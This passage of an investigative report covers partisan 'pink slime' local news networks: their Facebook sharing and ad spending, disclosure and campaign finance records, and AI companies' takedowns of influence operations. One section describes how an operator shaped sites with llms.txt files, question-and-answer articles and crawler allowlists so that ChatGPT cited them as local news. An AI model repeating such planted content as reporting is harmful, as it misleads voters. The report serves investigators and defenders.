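*Trends of Pink Slime Journalism Advertisement Expenditure and Spread on Facebook* (Lepird, Ng and Carley, 2025) followed the links over a longer period, from 2019 to August 2024, and collected about 1.1 million posts from pages and 43,357 from groups. It treats the group posts as news shared by ordinary people. The groups had a median of 1,075 members, and many were openly political, with names such as "Philadelphia 8th Ward GOP" and "Middle Georgia Young Democrats".

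Ordinary followers of a popular page can easily look coordinated. Some may share its articles with their local party groups within a minute or so of posting, and the same people may do this every day. Newsrooms produce the same pattern on purpose. A newspaper chain can schedule one investigation to appear on 40 of its pages at 7 o'clock, and software that measures the time between posts would find them perfectly coordinated. Unlike a covert network, though, the chain says openly who owns those pages.

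Lepird and colleagues do not test whether people working for an operator made any of the group posts. An operator could join a local group and post like any other member, so knowing whether a post appeared on a page or in a group is not enough to tell for certain whether it was planned promotion or spontaneous sharing.

The numbers also depend on what counts as pink slime. Of the 43,357 group posts, 21,878 linked to sites belonging to Star, a conservative organisation with only 11 sites in the study. The American Independent, a liberal organisation, had 6,682 group posts, but the vast majority of posts linking to it went to its main site rather than the smaller ones aimed at swing states. Metric Media had 5,409 group posts spread over hundreds of sites.

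Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, so the collection stops before the last ten weeks of that year's presidential campaign. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open mainly to approved researchers at universities and non-profits, so most reporters can't run the same search. Investigators without access can still copy posts by hand from pages they already suspect, but they need a large collection of posts to find unknown accounts. The loss of CrowdTangle, which was unrelated to language models, probably affects the signal more than any change in how captions are written.

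### From free posts to paid ones

Even with full data, detection based on coordinated sharing would have had fewer posts to analyse by 2024. Facebook pages carried 392,849 posts about Metric Media's sites in 2020 and 213,249 in 2022, but only 4,735 in the first eight months of 2024. At that rate, the full-year total for 2024 would be about 98 per cent lower than in 2020. Lepird and colleagues interpret the drop as a business decision to buy advertisements instead, because Metric Media's spending rose over the same period.

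They measured the spending with Meta's Ad Library, a public collection of political advertisements that lists who paid for each one, roughly how much, and how often Facebook displayed it. They searched for the names of five pink slime organisations and found 14,581 advertisements from three of them, placed between 2018 and 2024. The other two, Star and the smaller Local Report, had none.

| Facebook advertising | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
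|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | $910,159 | none | $6,909,697 |
| Metric Media | $208,605 | $400,039 | $977,253 |
| American Independent | none | $331,713 | $65,235 |
| Total | $1,118,763 | $731,752 | $7,952,185 |

Advertising spending in 2024 was about seven times the 2020 total, and Courier accounted for 87 per cent of the 2024 figure. Pink slime advertising therefore reached $8 million that year if Courier belongs in the category, which is disputed, but only $1 million if it doesn't. Even without Courier, spending rose about fivefold, though from only about $209,000.

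Facebook displayed the 2024 advertisements 328 million times, compared with 106 million in 2020. Both figures include repeat displays to the same person.

Lepird and colleagues also compared spending in each state with eight features of the state, including its wealth, education and median age. Only the closeness of the state's 2020 presidential result had a statistically significant relationship with spending. The organisations spent more in states with closer results, with a correlation of −0.52 in both 2022 and 2024. The audiences differed by party. People aged 55 or over accounted for 53 per cent of the displays of Metric Media's advertisements, and women accounted for 70 per cent of American Independent's and 57 per cent of Courier's.

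The advertisements could be as repetitive as the articles. In 2022, two headlines began with the same national figure for inflation under Joe Biden and differed only in the state rate that followed, Arizona's in one and Michigan's in the other. Searching the Ad Library for the shared text would have found both. A language model can write a different headline for each state, which would defeat this search, but the library would still show the payer, the dates and the states the advertiser chose.

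Between elections, the advertisements turned to subjects such as court rulings. One about a dispute over road tolls was shown more than 22,000 times in 2023. Lepird and colleagues suggest that such stories may keep the pages active and make them look like nonpartisan local news until the next campaign. An investigator who checked a page only in a non-election year might therefore see nothing political.

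Lepird and colleagues also claim, on weak evidence, that advertising increased the number of posts in Facebook groups. Across sites, advertising spending explained 35 per cent of the variation in how often groups shared a site. But an operator may spend more on sites that are already popular, or spending and sharing may both rise before an election. Star bought no advertisements and still accounted for half of all the group posts.

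The study searched for organisations that researchers already knew, so it could not have discovered a new one. The Ad Library is more useful for finding the other pages that a known payer promotes, or for learning who paid for a page's advertisements when its site names no owner. For example, The Markup reports that during the 2025 fight over redrawing California's congressional districts, the *California Courier*'s Facebook advertisements linked to articles attacking Democrats, including Governor Gavin Newsom, and few criticised Republicans. A reader would want to know who paid for them, but the site has no information about its owner, even though its Facebook page says "Our mission is transparency". Neither the site's writers nor the Lincoln Club answered The Markup's questions about its origins.

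Buying advertisements is not suspicious in itself, because genuine newsrooms and campaigns do it too. Some promotion also leaves no trace on an operator's own accounts, so software that compares the times of Facebook posts will miss it. Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* (2022) reports that candidates and campaigns cited sites from the Democratic-aligned network, which included the *Mile High Sentinel* and the *Southern Colorado Times*, in their own political advertisements as if they were independent newspapers. Metric Media also sends printed mailers that look like local news, according to the Tow Center.

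### NPR's chatbot test

The operator of the 37 mostly pro-Democratic sites registered in September 2026 made them easy for chatbots to use. When NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, the answer listed Sean McCann first and described McCann's published plan as the most detailed. It cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, where every article was about McCann.

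When a chatbot with web access answers such a question, software typically turns the question into search queries, retrieves pages from an index, and passes their text to the language model. The model then writes an answer and links to some of the pages. Thousands of pages cover a presidential race, but only a handful may cover one House candidate's housing policy. A site that devotes every article to that candidate can be the closest match, even if nobody has shared it on social media.

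On 22 and 23 October NPR put 37 questions about candidates to ChatGPT, Google's chatbot Gemini and ordinary Google search, as Bot Mutiny describes.

| Service | Result |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Cited the network in 19 answers: 17 cited a site posing as a local news outlet, and 2 cited the network's state-level sites |
| Gemini | Never cited the network, and declined to answer 7 questions |
| Google search | No site from the network on the first page of results, and no mention in the AI summary |

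Bot Mutiny reports that ChatGPT cited another of the network's sites, the *Wolverine State Report*, in every answer about five Michigan city council candidates the site had covered. Established newsrooms often don't cover city council races.

NPR wrote the questions to find out whether the chatbots would use this network, and voters ask about many other things. The 19 out of 37 figure therefore does not mean that half of ChatGPT's election answers rely on fake newspapers. NPR also ran each question only once, and the same question can produce a significantly different answer the next time.

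NPR later ran one query five times, and ChatGPT cited the *Beacon* in all five answers. The citation was probably not a fluke, because five out of five would happen less than one time in twenty if the true citation rate for that query were below 55 per cent. Only some of the answers still described McCann as having the most detailed plan.

NPR's test found none of the sites in Gemini's answers, but this result is harder to interpret because Google may already have acted against them. VisionHeight, the security company that linked the sites, found that at least one was on Google's first page of results in early October, above Ballotpedia, an established reference site on American elections. Google spokesperson Davis Thompson told NPR that the company had detected a policy violation in this instance and taken "swift action", and that its AI features use the same ranking systems as its search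 engine. If Google acted before 22 October, an earlier test might have found the sites in Gemini's answers too.

OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans replied that ChatGPT's search tools cite a range of sources so that people can judge for themselves, and that the company works to improve responses when someone reports a problem. NPR ran its five repeated queries after this reply, and it is unclear what OpenAI has changed. Letting readers judge for themselves is a weak safeguard here, because the *Beacon* looks like a small local news site to anyone who follows the link.

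Chatbots did better in an earlier test, which Huo (2026) describes in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*. NPR and NewsGuard developed the queries from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, although AI summaries above search results did worse.

The two results are compatible because the tests measured different things. A false story about a war often has a published correction that a chatbot can find. An article that praises a candidate's housing plan may contain nothing false, but the site misleads readers by claiming to be a local newspaper. A chatbot could therefore score perfectly on fact-checking and still present a campaign's message as reporting.

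Investigators can use chatbot citations to find sites, much as search alerts led Manach to many of the French ones. Asking several chatbots about every House race in a state and listing the unfamiliar local titles in their answers would probably produce a better starting list than a random sample of local news sites. A citation does not show that a language model wrote the article, that two sites are connected, or who runs them. Search companies can also change what their products cite from week to week, so investigators need to save each answer with its date.

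### llms.txt files and crawler permissions

NPR found several features that suggest the operator wanted chatbots to read the sites. Many articles were written as questions and answers, with questions like those a user might type. The *Beacon*'s source code labelled its pages as news articles. Every site had a file called llms.txt and explicitly allowed a long list of AI crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages for AI companies.

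An llms.txt file is a plain-text guide to a website for language models. Websites normally surround their articles with menus, advertisements and code that a model does not need. The file sits at a standard address on the site and lists the main pages, usually with a link and a short description of each. AI companies are not obliged to read it. NPR's test does not show whether ChatGPT used the files or would have cited the sites just as often without them.

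Publishers set crawler permissions in an older file, robots.txt, which lists the programs they want to keep away from all or part of a site. A crawler may normally visit any site that doesn't exclude it, so most publishers who welcome AI crawlers don't need to name them. Many newspapers ask AI crawlers to stay away because they want payment for their articles. A supposed local paper that names and welcomes a long list of AI crawlers is therefore unusual.

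The llms.txt file is a stronger signal the fewer ordinary sites have one. Alisha Ukani, a researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that most websites do not, but "most" could mean 60 per cent or 99 per cent. In a hypothetical search of 10,000 local news sites, 50 belong to one operator who puts the file on all of them. If 10 per cent of the other sites have the file, the search returns about 1,045 sites, and fewer than 5 per cent of them belong to the operator. If only 1 per cent of the others have it, the search returns about 150 sites, and a third of them belong to the operator.

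The signal is also likely to get weaker. Some WordPress plug-ins can now create the file automatically, and marketing firms advise ordinary businesses to make their sites easy for chatbots to read, which campaigns have the same reason to do. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to optimise their message for chatbots, and that the deception lies in pretending to be a news outlet. An openly partisan site could have the same file and permissions as most of the 37.

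The contents of these files are better evidence than their existence. If 37 sites list the same 30 crawlers in the same unusual order, including the same misspelled name, they probably copied the list from one source, though that source might be a public template. Language models make it easy to write a different file for each site, but an operator has little reason to do so because readers never open these files.

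An llms.txt file can also save investigators work, because NPR found that these sites list every article in theirs, so one download gives the titles of everything a site has published. On the *Beacon*, the list would show that every story is about one candidate, which is harder to notice on a front page laid out like a newspaper.

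## Money, ownership and disclosure records

The 37 sites registered on 15 September 2026 clearly belong together, but nobody has publicly named their operator. Registration times do not show who it is, so an investigator needs a record in which somebody had to identify themselves, such as a campaign finance report or an advertiser's declaration to Facebook.

Like registration times, these records do not depend on the articles' text. How an operator is organised and where it spends money determine whether it appears in them.

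### Who has to file, and what they can leave out

| Record | Who provides it | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign finance report | Political committees, which list their donors and the suppliers they pay | What a supplier did for the money, and whom it paid in turn |
| Company register entry | Companies, in the state where they form | In some states, every owner and manager |
| Non-profit tax return | Most tax-exempt groups, once a year | The names of donors |
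| Platform ad disclosure | Anyone who buys political ads on Facebook or Instagram | Who owns the site the ad links to, and who funds the payer |
| Privacy policy | Many sites that collect readers' data | Often the operator's name |

A company register may list only a registered agent, the person or firm that accepts legal papers for the company. Shantel LLC, whose email address appeared on the revived *Southwest Journal* site, was a Delaware company, and Delaware does not ask new companies for their owners' names.

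A non-profit that uses the calendar year can take until the following November to file its tax return, so a return covering the 2026 campaign may not appear until after the 2027 elections. The public copy leaves out donors' names, but non-profits have to list the grants they make. If one non-profit funds another, the gift can appear on the donor's own return.

Privacy policies can reveal who runs a site because they often name the company legally responsible for readers' data. European law requires this, but US law generally does not. In 2019, a policy naming Locality Labs helped the Tow Center link sites to the Timpone networks.

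### Metric Media's funding

The Tow Center later used most of these records to trace who paid the companies linked to Metric Media. Its 2022 Columbia Journalism Review article, *‘Pink slime’ network gets $1.6M election boost from PACs*, reported payments from three conservative political action committees (PACs) before that year's midterms.

| Committee | Largest funder | Payments to the network | Stated purpose |
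|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration PAC | Richard Uihlein, founder of a shipping-supply company | $1,366,572 | Consulting and "production costs" |
| People Who Play by the Rules | Uihlein | $226,668 | Text messages, robocalls and websites |
| Defend Texas Liberty | Timothy Dunn, an oil and gas executive | $57,075 | Advertising |

The payments total about $1.65 million, and none of the stated purposes mentions news coverage. More than four-fifths of the money came from Restoration PAC under descriptions that could cover almost anything.

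The committee Defend Texas Liberty backed Don Huffines, who challenged Governor Greg Abbott in the 2022 Republican primary. More than fifty stories featuring Huffines ran on 16 of Metric Media's Texas sites in January and February. In March, the committee paid Pipeline Advisors, one of Timpone's companies. The timing suggests the payment may have been for the stories, but the filing lists it as "advertising", which isn't enough to confirm that.

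Jeanne Ives, a Republican congressional candidate in Illinois, paid Timpone's businesses $55,000 over three years while his Illinois sites covered her very favourably. *The New York Times* uncovered the payments in 2020, according to Media Nation's *A pink-slime network is looking for ‘anti-American’ teaching materials*. Ives said they were for web services and Facebook advertisements. Timpone denies taking money to run articles and has called the accusation a slur "without a shred of evidence", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, *Right-wing 'zombie' papers attack Illinois Democrats ahead of elections*.

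The filings are much better evidence that a business relationship existed. Lawyers for Bradley Cameron, an executive at both Pipeline Advisors and Pipeline Media, told the Tow Center that Pipeline Advisors had never received PAC funding and was unrelated to Pipeline Media. But two committees had reported paying Pipeline Advisors, and Timpone was also an executive at both companies. The lawyers did not reply when the Tow Center asked them to explain.

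Illinois company records listed Dunn as a manager of Pipeline Media, a role the payments alone would not have revealed. He had given more than $5 million to Defend Texas Liberty, which was paying Pipeline Media's network.

Filings can also explain a technical match. Several sites attacking J.B. Pritzker, the Democratic governor of Illinois, shared servers and analytics codes with LGIS newspapers such as the *Kane County Reporter*. The attack sites carried the name of People Who Play by the Rules, a committee that had reported paying Pipeline Media $10,000 for a "website", so it was evidently a client. Without the filing, an investigator might have thought that LGIS ran the sites.

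The non-profit side of the network is harder to trace. Donors Trust, which distributes money to conservative causes, gave the Metric Media Foundation $1.27 million in 2020, just under half the revenue the foundation reported for the year. Donors Trust does not have to name its donors, so public records do not show where the money originally came from.

The Tow Center could find no payments for some of the network's activity. Voters in Arizona received a printed *Grand Canyon Times* with pages paid for by the Saving Arizona PAC, which was largely funded by the investor Peter Thiel. In Kansas, a *Catholic Tribune* arrived before a vote on abortion with the return address of CatholicVote, an advocacy group. The Tow Center identified both organisations from the papers themselves. Federal law requires reports for only a narrow range of advertisements, and a payment can also go through an intermediary.

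### The complaint over Dan Proft's Illinois papers

In October 2016 an Illinois resident, Kim Savage, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) about free, unsolicited newspapers sent to voters' mailboxes. Savage alleged that Liberty Principles, Proft's political committee, was using them to help Tonia Khouri, a Republican candidate for Congress, without declaring it. An article in the *DuPage Policy Journal* introduced Khouri in one sentence and then quoted two paragraphs from her Facebook page.

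According to the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report* on the case, Proft's federal committee raised $1.78 million in 2014, all but $2,000 of it from Uihlein, and passed $1.8 million to a state committee that Proft also ran. The state committee reported paying $329,082 for newspaper advertising between February and October 2016 to Newsinator, a Timpone company that distributed the papers until LGIS took over that year. Those figures come from reports that the state committee amended in January 2019, more than two years after the election.

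Company records and archived web pages showed further ties between Liberty Principles and LGIS. Proft was both treasurer of Liberty Principles and part-owner of LGIS, and the lawyer who represented the state committee before the Illinois election board was also LGIS's registered agent. In the spring of 2016, the sites' About pages stated that Liberty Principles was funding the printed papers. By the end of August, the *DuPage Policy Journal* credited only "advocacy groups who share our beliefs in limited government". The Internet Archive preserved the earlier wording from other titles in the group.

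LGIS argued that it was a news organisation covered by the press exemption, which keeps ordinary journalism from counting as campaign spending. The FEC's lawyers thought Proft's two roles complicated that claim, but they advised the commissioners not to decide the question because they had too little evidence that anyone had coordinated the articles with Khouri's campaign, and the articles had cost little.

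According to the FEC's *MUR #7148*, its case summary, the commissioners voted 4–0 to dismiss the coordination claims. They split 2–2 on whether to pursue Liberty Principles, LGIS and Locality Labs under the rules requiring political material to state who paid for it. The FEC's *Certification* (2019) dates the votes to 23 July 2019. The tie meant the commission took no action on the missing statement. The commission did not find that the papers were independent of Proft's committee, and the lawyers' report describes in detail the money that passed between them.

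The Illinois election board found that three complaints against the state committee in 2016 had justifiable grounds, and told it to identify itself as the payer in future. Proft then stopped paying through the committee, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *‘Disinformation Weekly’* (2022). When the papers returned before the 2022 election, a board spokesperson said there was no evidence that Proft's new committee, People Who Play by the Rules, was funding them. Later that month, NPR reported that Proft had admitted on air that the new committee helped fund them. The copies NPR examined disclosed no funding.

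The Illinois papers appeared in other records even when they were missing from the state's. Meta's ad library showed that they spent at least $183,000 on more than 3,550 Facebook and Instagram ads between 2018 and October 2022. The postage permit on the 2022 mailings belonged to Paddock Publications, which owned the *Daily Herald*, a genuine suburban newspaper, and printed LGIS's papers under contract. Such a permit can be traced to the printer, who knows the customer. Paddock cancelled the contract in September 2022 after criticism from Pritzker's campaign.

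### The Mount Vernon News and a solar farm

Metric Media runs the *Mount Vernon News*, an established newspaper in Knox County, Ohio, so readers could find out who owned it, but they could not easily see who was behind a campaign that the paper's coverage supported.

In late 2023 the *News*, the county's only newspaper, began publishing frequent stories about Frasier Solar, a plan to replace farmland the size of 630 football fields with solar panels. Nearly all of them criticised the plan. A new "grassroots" group invited residents to a town hall with a speaker who denied that humans cause climate change. Text messages urged people to vote for two county commission candidates who opposed the project, and in March 2024 residents received an unfamiliar newspaper that contained only attacks on it.

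An investigation of the campaign by Floodlight, ProPublica and the Tow Center, which Dan Kennedy reposted on Media Nation, found that finances and overlapping agendas connected the group, the texts and the newspapers. A former executive of Ariel Corporation, the county's largest employer and a major maker of natural gas compressors, was working behind the scenes.

An investigator who checked only the ownership of the *News* would have identified its owner correctly but missed the gas interests, because identifying an outlet's operator does not identify everyone who benefits from its coverage.

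### One Nation's six sites

Advertising records led directly to the operator of the *Alaska Navigator*, the site whose backdated article someone had added with FakerPress. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites*, published on 6 August 2026, reports that Meta's advertising disclosures named One Nation as the payer for advertisements promoting the *Navigator* and five other sites in states with important Senate races:

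- *Maine Policy Updates*
- *Ohio Pulse*
- *Iowa Voice*
- *Peach State Post*
- *New Hampshire Daily*

One Nation had spent between $198,900 and $274,640 promoting the six on Meta's platforms. The total is a range because Meta publishes spending as ranges.

The advertisements named One Nation, a political group, as the payer but did not say that it also ran the site they linked to. Readers could easily have thought the group was paying to promote a favourable story in an independent paper. The *Peach State Post* had also reprinted an entire story from 11Alive, an Atlanta news station, above a link to read more.

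One Nation is a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, so it does not have to disclose its donors. The advertising disclosures therefore named the operator but not its donors. CREW, a watchdog group, has argued that some such organisations are really political committees and should have to name their donors. CREW sued the FEC in 2019 over its inaction on Freedom Vote, an Ohio group that had spent 80 per cent of its budget on politics, but later withdrew the case.

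Three weeks after the first report, *Senate GOP’s fake news website falsely links Democrat to murder* (Legum, 2026) described a seventh site, *The North Carolinian*. The site presented itself as independent journalism, but the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC of Senate Republicans, controlled it and paid for ads promoting its articles. One article linked a murder to prison releases under former governor Roy Cooper, although the killing happened in South Carolina and the accused man had been released from a jail there.

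The Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC, has to report its donors. One of them is One Nation, which has given it more than $70 million in this election cycle and can keep its own donors secret. The super PAC's filings therefore trace that money only as far as One Nation.

### Two sites with an incomplete trail

Advertising records were less helpful with the *California Courier*. The Markup found that the outlet had spent more than $80,000 on Meta advertisements since 2021, but the records did not identify its owner. Other Lincoln Media sites named their operator in their privacy policies. The *Courier* has no such disclosure, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study of the network did not include it.

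The evidence connecting the *Courier* to the Lincoln Club is indirect. Few of its articles carry a byline, but one named writer mentions in a social media profile creating content for the Lincoln Media Foundation. The foundation also announced a documentary about the Palisades fire in Los Angeles on its Facebook page, and an hour later the *Courier* promoted the film on its own page without mentioning the foundation. These clues make a connection likely, but a contributor can write for several outlets, and neither clue shows who funds the *Courier*. The Lincoln Club itself channels money from anonymous donors.

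The Democratic-aligned sites that Axios uncovered in 2022 all credited Local Report Inc., a Florida company, as their operator, according to *Democratic operatives running ‘pink slime’ network of fake local news sites* (Marcus, 2022). But the company's ownership remained opaque, so the disclosure did little to show readers whose interests the sites served.

Much of the sites' copy came from six writers at *The American Independent*, which the Democratic operative David Brock founded. Part of its funding comes from the non-profit arm of American Bridge, a Democratic super PAC. *The American Independent*'s executive editor told Marcus that it had expanded to bring readers fact-based local news where newspapers had closed. The publication called Local Report a "partner" that used its freely available articles, much as Timpone has described his companies as suppliers. Even if that account is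 true, the sites conceal who ran them. Lepird and colleagues found no Facebook advertisements from Local Report, so advertising records could not show who was behind it.

### When there is nothing to file

There are good reasons to rely on these records where they exist. They identify people and organisations, which matching servers rarely do, and some carry legal penalties for false statements. They also last, and improvements in AI writing don't alter them. In 2019, FEC lawyers could still reconstruct payments from 2014.

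An operator can stay out of disclosure records by spending very little. At $10 each, the domain names of the 37 sites uncovered in October 2026 would have cost $370. A federal committee has to itemise payments to one supplier once they pass $200, so if a committee had paid, the bill should appear in its filings, but probably as a payment to a registrar or a consultant, with nothing to connect it to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*.

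AI makes operators more likely to be missing from disclosure records. The 2022 committees appeared in the Tow Center's research because they hired outside companies to do work that took staff and money. An operator whose software writes the articles and builds the sites may have no supplier to pay. It also doesn't have to buy advertisements if chatbots bring readers to the sites, as ChatGPT could have done for the House-race network. The records would be as reliable as before for the operators they still cover.

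Operating from abroad can also keep a network out of US disclosure records. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate counted 2.8 million followers across the Facebook pages of the Cambodia-linked business that posed as American news outlets. A foreign company that raises no political money in the United States files nothing with the FEC, and as a commercial business it files no US non-profit return.

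Even when a group files disclosures, paying through an intermediary can hide what the money bought. A super PAC may report paying a consulting firm without saying which websites the firm commissioned, which is why Acutus's backers are still only suspected.

Finding nothing in these records means little, because a volunteer who runs an honest news site in a small town also makes no campaign filings and may never buy an advertisement.

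### Disclosure rules in 2025 and 2026

Broadcasters in the United States have long had to disclose their owners. Federal Communications Commission rules cover both ownership and investors, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*. A newspaper that exists only online needs no broadcasting licence, so it has no equivalent duty.

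Federal election rules require registered political committees to state on their public websites who paid for them, but One Nation is not registered as one. In September 2026, no federal rule required people to disclose payments for political support on social media, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by State and Federal Communications (2026), a firm that tracks lobbying and election law.

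In March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their real owners to a federal register. This made company ownership harder for law enforcement to trace, but the public never had access to the register.

Of the changes to disclosure law, New York's addresses the problem most directly. The state's 2019 law did not explicitly cover websites set up by independent spending committees, according to Reinvent Albany's *Memo of Support for S1030 Gonzalez A3415 McDonald* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 5 December 2025 (Burns, *Bill Expanding Political Disclaimer Requirements in NYS Signed into Law*). The amendment, published by the New York State Senate as *An Act to amend the election law* (2025), requires a "Paid for by" notice on every page of a public website that a political committee pays for, hosts or operates.

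Putting the notice on every page matters because people often arrive from Facebook or a chatbot and see only one article. A small line at the bottom of a page, like One Nation's, is easier to miss. But the law applies only to committees. If a New York operator moved the payments out of its committee, as Proft did in Illinois, it would no longer have to post the notice.

California already required anyone paid by a committee to post political content online to disclose it, but those who broke the rule faced no fines. On 19 September 2026, the state enacted a bill that makes both the poster and the committee liable for penalties (CalMatters, *AB 1130*, 2026). Committees must also mark such payments in their campaign reports, which would give investigators a new entry to search. The bill would affect a site like the *California Courier* only if a committee had paid it to publish something.

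In Kansas, by contrast, committees no longer have to name each vendor they pay through an advertising agency, public relations firm or political consultant, according to State and Federal Communications (2026). If a consultant hired a network of local news sites, the network's name could now be missing from the committee's report.

None of these changes would make a group like One Nation name its donors. A New York bill introduced in June 2025 would require independent political advertisements to identify their top three donors, according to FOX 5 New York's *NYS Senate bill would require 'paid for' disclosure on political ads*. A 2025 Hawaii House of Representatives bill, *Relating to Campaign Finance*, targets shell organisations that obscure who funds election advertising.

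New York's legislature has also passed the FAIR News Act, which would require a prominent label on news that generative AI "substantially" created. Unions for actors and writers backed it (Manfredi, *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*, 2026). The attorney general could fine a publisher $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for later ones. On 1 October 2026 the bill was awaiting the governor's decision (R Street Institute, *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom*, 2026).

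The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that the bill never defines "substantially" and that small newsrooms could least afford to comply. The bill exempts work eligible for copyright, so editors would have to resolve an unsettled legal question for each article. Genuine local papers that use AI would bear the cost, while an operator abroad could probably ignore the law. The labeling requirement also wouldn't affect an operator that hid its ownership and paid people to write.

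## What AI companies can see

An operator abroad can stay out of US campaign records, but if it writes its articles with ChatGPT, they all pass through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI can store each prompt and reply, along with the time and the account's login and payment details. If one account writes for twenty supposedly separate newspapers, these records link all twenty, even if no two articles share a sentence. Templated networks offered no such signal because the operator or its supplier ran the software and no AI company handled the text.

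### Matching an article to an account

An investigator at the company can search its stored replies for a passage from a suspicious article, or search the web for text that a suspicious account has generated. A long match is almost never a coincidence, because models choose words partly at random. In the earlier perplexity example, each word was on average a choice among 2.4 equally likely options, so the chance that the same prompt would produce the same 50 words again is about (1/2.4)⁵⁰, or 1 in 10¹⁹.

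The time of a request helps rule out an innocent explanation, such as a reader pasting a published article into ChatGPT to ask about it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a campaign in defence of Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. A Russian-speaking user used ChatGPT to edit an article about him on 26 October 2025, and it appeared on news sites the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist.

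However, if an operator buys an article-writing tool that runs on an AI company's model, the company may see only the toolmaker's account, which could serve thousands of unrelated customers.

### OpenAI's cases from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) announced on 16 August that the company had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts used to write about the US presidential campaign and other subjects. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) gave a fuller account in October. The accounts had been used to write 700- to 900-word articles for five websites, some posing as progressive and others as conservative. OpenAI describes them as partisan sites focused on the United States, not as local papers, so they resemble pink slime mainly in hiding who ran them.

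Microsoft had already reported some of the sites. OpenAI found from its records that the accounts writing for them had also written comments for more than a dozen fake people on X and one on Instagram, a connection it says it made for the first time. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account, which posed as a supporter of Scottish independence, belonged to an Iranian network it had disrupted in 2022. An investigator comparing a long article about Gaza with a short comment on Scotland would have had little reason to link them.

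The ban did not end the operation. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that accounts prompting in Persian were again producing batches of English and Spanish comments for X accounts that posed as residents of the countries they wrote about.

OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reports that a Russian operation also resumed writing for websites that posed as the same African and British news outlets that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier. Its accounts also wrote advertisements for Russian companies and for unlicensed online gambling, and the gambling work would have been hard to discover from the sites alone. OpenAI concluded that the operator was probably a marketing firm that ran influence campaigns for hire.

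OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on 25 August, describes the newest case, in which ChatGPT users in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. None of the articles on the institute's website came from OpenAI's models, but the users' social media posts led OpenAI to the site and to a dozen Telegram channels for which one of the users had made logos. An operator can therefore expose a site by using an AI company's model for a minor task, even if it writes the articles some other way.

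### One account, many unrelated sites

One case in the February 2026 report shows that sites can publish text from the same account without sharing an owner. A user who probably worked in Russia wrote articles about African politics and sometimes pasted in Russian-language instructions from a manager. Facebook pages posing as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola carried some of this material, and Meta removed them. But the longer articles appeared on a range of African news websites, many under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". OpenAI treats those websites as real outlets that the operator had persuaded or tricked into publishing its work. Linking every site that ran a Godsin article would have wrongly included these outlets in the network.

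The second case involved Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One ChatGPT user linked to Rybar generated seven posts from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on six different X accounts, none with a declared connection to Rybar. OpenAI could not determine how the text reached those accounts, which also published material that OpenAI's models had not written. Rybar may run the accounts, or their owners may get text from Rybar, much as newspapers once bought stories from Journatic.

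An honest newspaper chain would leave a similar record in an AI company's logs if one employee used the company's model to write the weather reports for all the chain's titles. The logs are very strong evidence of where a text came from, but determining who controls the sites takes other evidence.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's reports combine private records with public evidence, and readers can test only the public part.

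| What OpenAI reported | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Six Facebook pages posing as Argentine news outlets belonged to the Rudnev campaign | The pages all dated from 14 and 15 October 2025, and four listed managers in Pakistan, Armenia or Uruguay |
| "Dr Manuel Godsin" is probably an invention | The University of Bergen's library has no trace of the doctorate he claimed, and his photograph matches one on a St Petersburg law student's profile |
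| The Burke Institute filled its site with other people's work | Of 36 sampled articles, 34 had originals elsewhere, including one on migration that the site credited to a food scientist |
| The users prompted in Russian and generated the posts | Nothing public |

The last row contains the signal itself, so outsiders have to take the company's word for it. Confirmation from another company with separate records helps, as Meta's did in the Iranian case.

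Outsiders have corrected OpenAI on a public part of its evidence. In 2024 OpenAI put the Stop News operation in category 3 on a scale of influence from 1 to 6, mainly because several British websites appeared to be its partners. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, and independent researchers then showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operator had exploited technical flaws to add its material to the sites without their administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to 2. Outsiders could not have found a mistake in how OpenAI matched articles to accounts, because that evidence is not public.

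Each company also sees only its own users. The Stop News operators made videos with other companies' tools, which OpenAI could not identify, and the user behind the Godsin articles also worked with Google's Gemini. In such cases one company may have only part of the evidence.

### DCWeekly before and after AI

DCWeekly posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists and constantly updated stories. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian operation. It had helped spread false stories about Ukraine, including a claim, repeated by members of the US Congress, that President Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The network behind it is known as both CopyCop and Storm-1516, and researchers attribute many of its sites to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who lives in Moscow. After *The New York Times* reported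 on several newer sites in 2024, Dougan said he owned them but denied that they were part of a Russian operation, according to Recorded Future (2024).

DCWeekly is useful for research because it changed how it produced articles while researchers could still download everything it had published. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023 for *Generative propaganda*. Until 20 September, the site copied articles word for word, mostly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and at most replaced the source's name with its own. After that date the wording was new, and searching for a sentence found no match.

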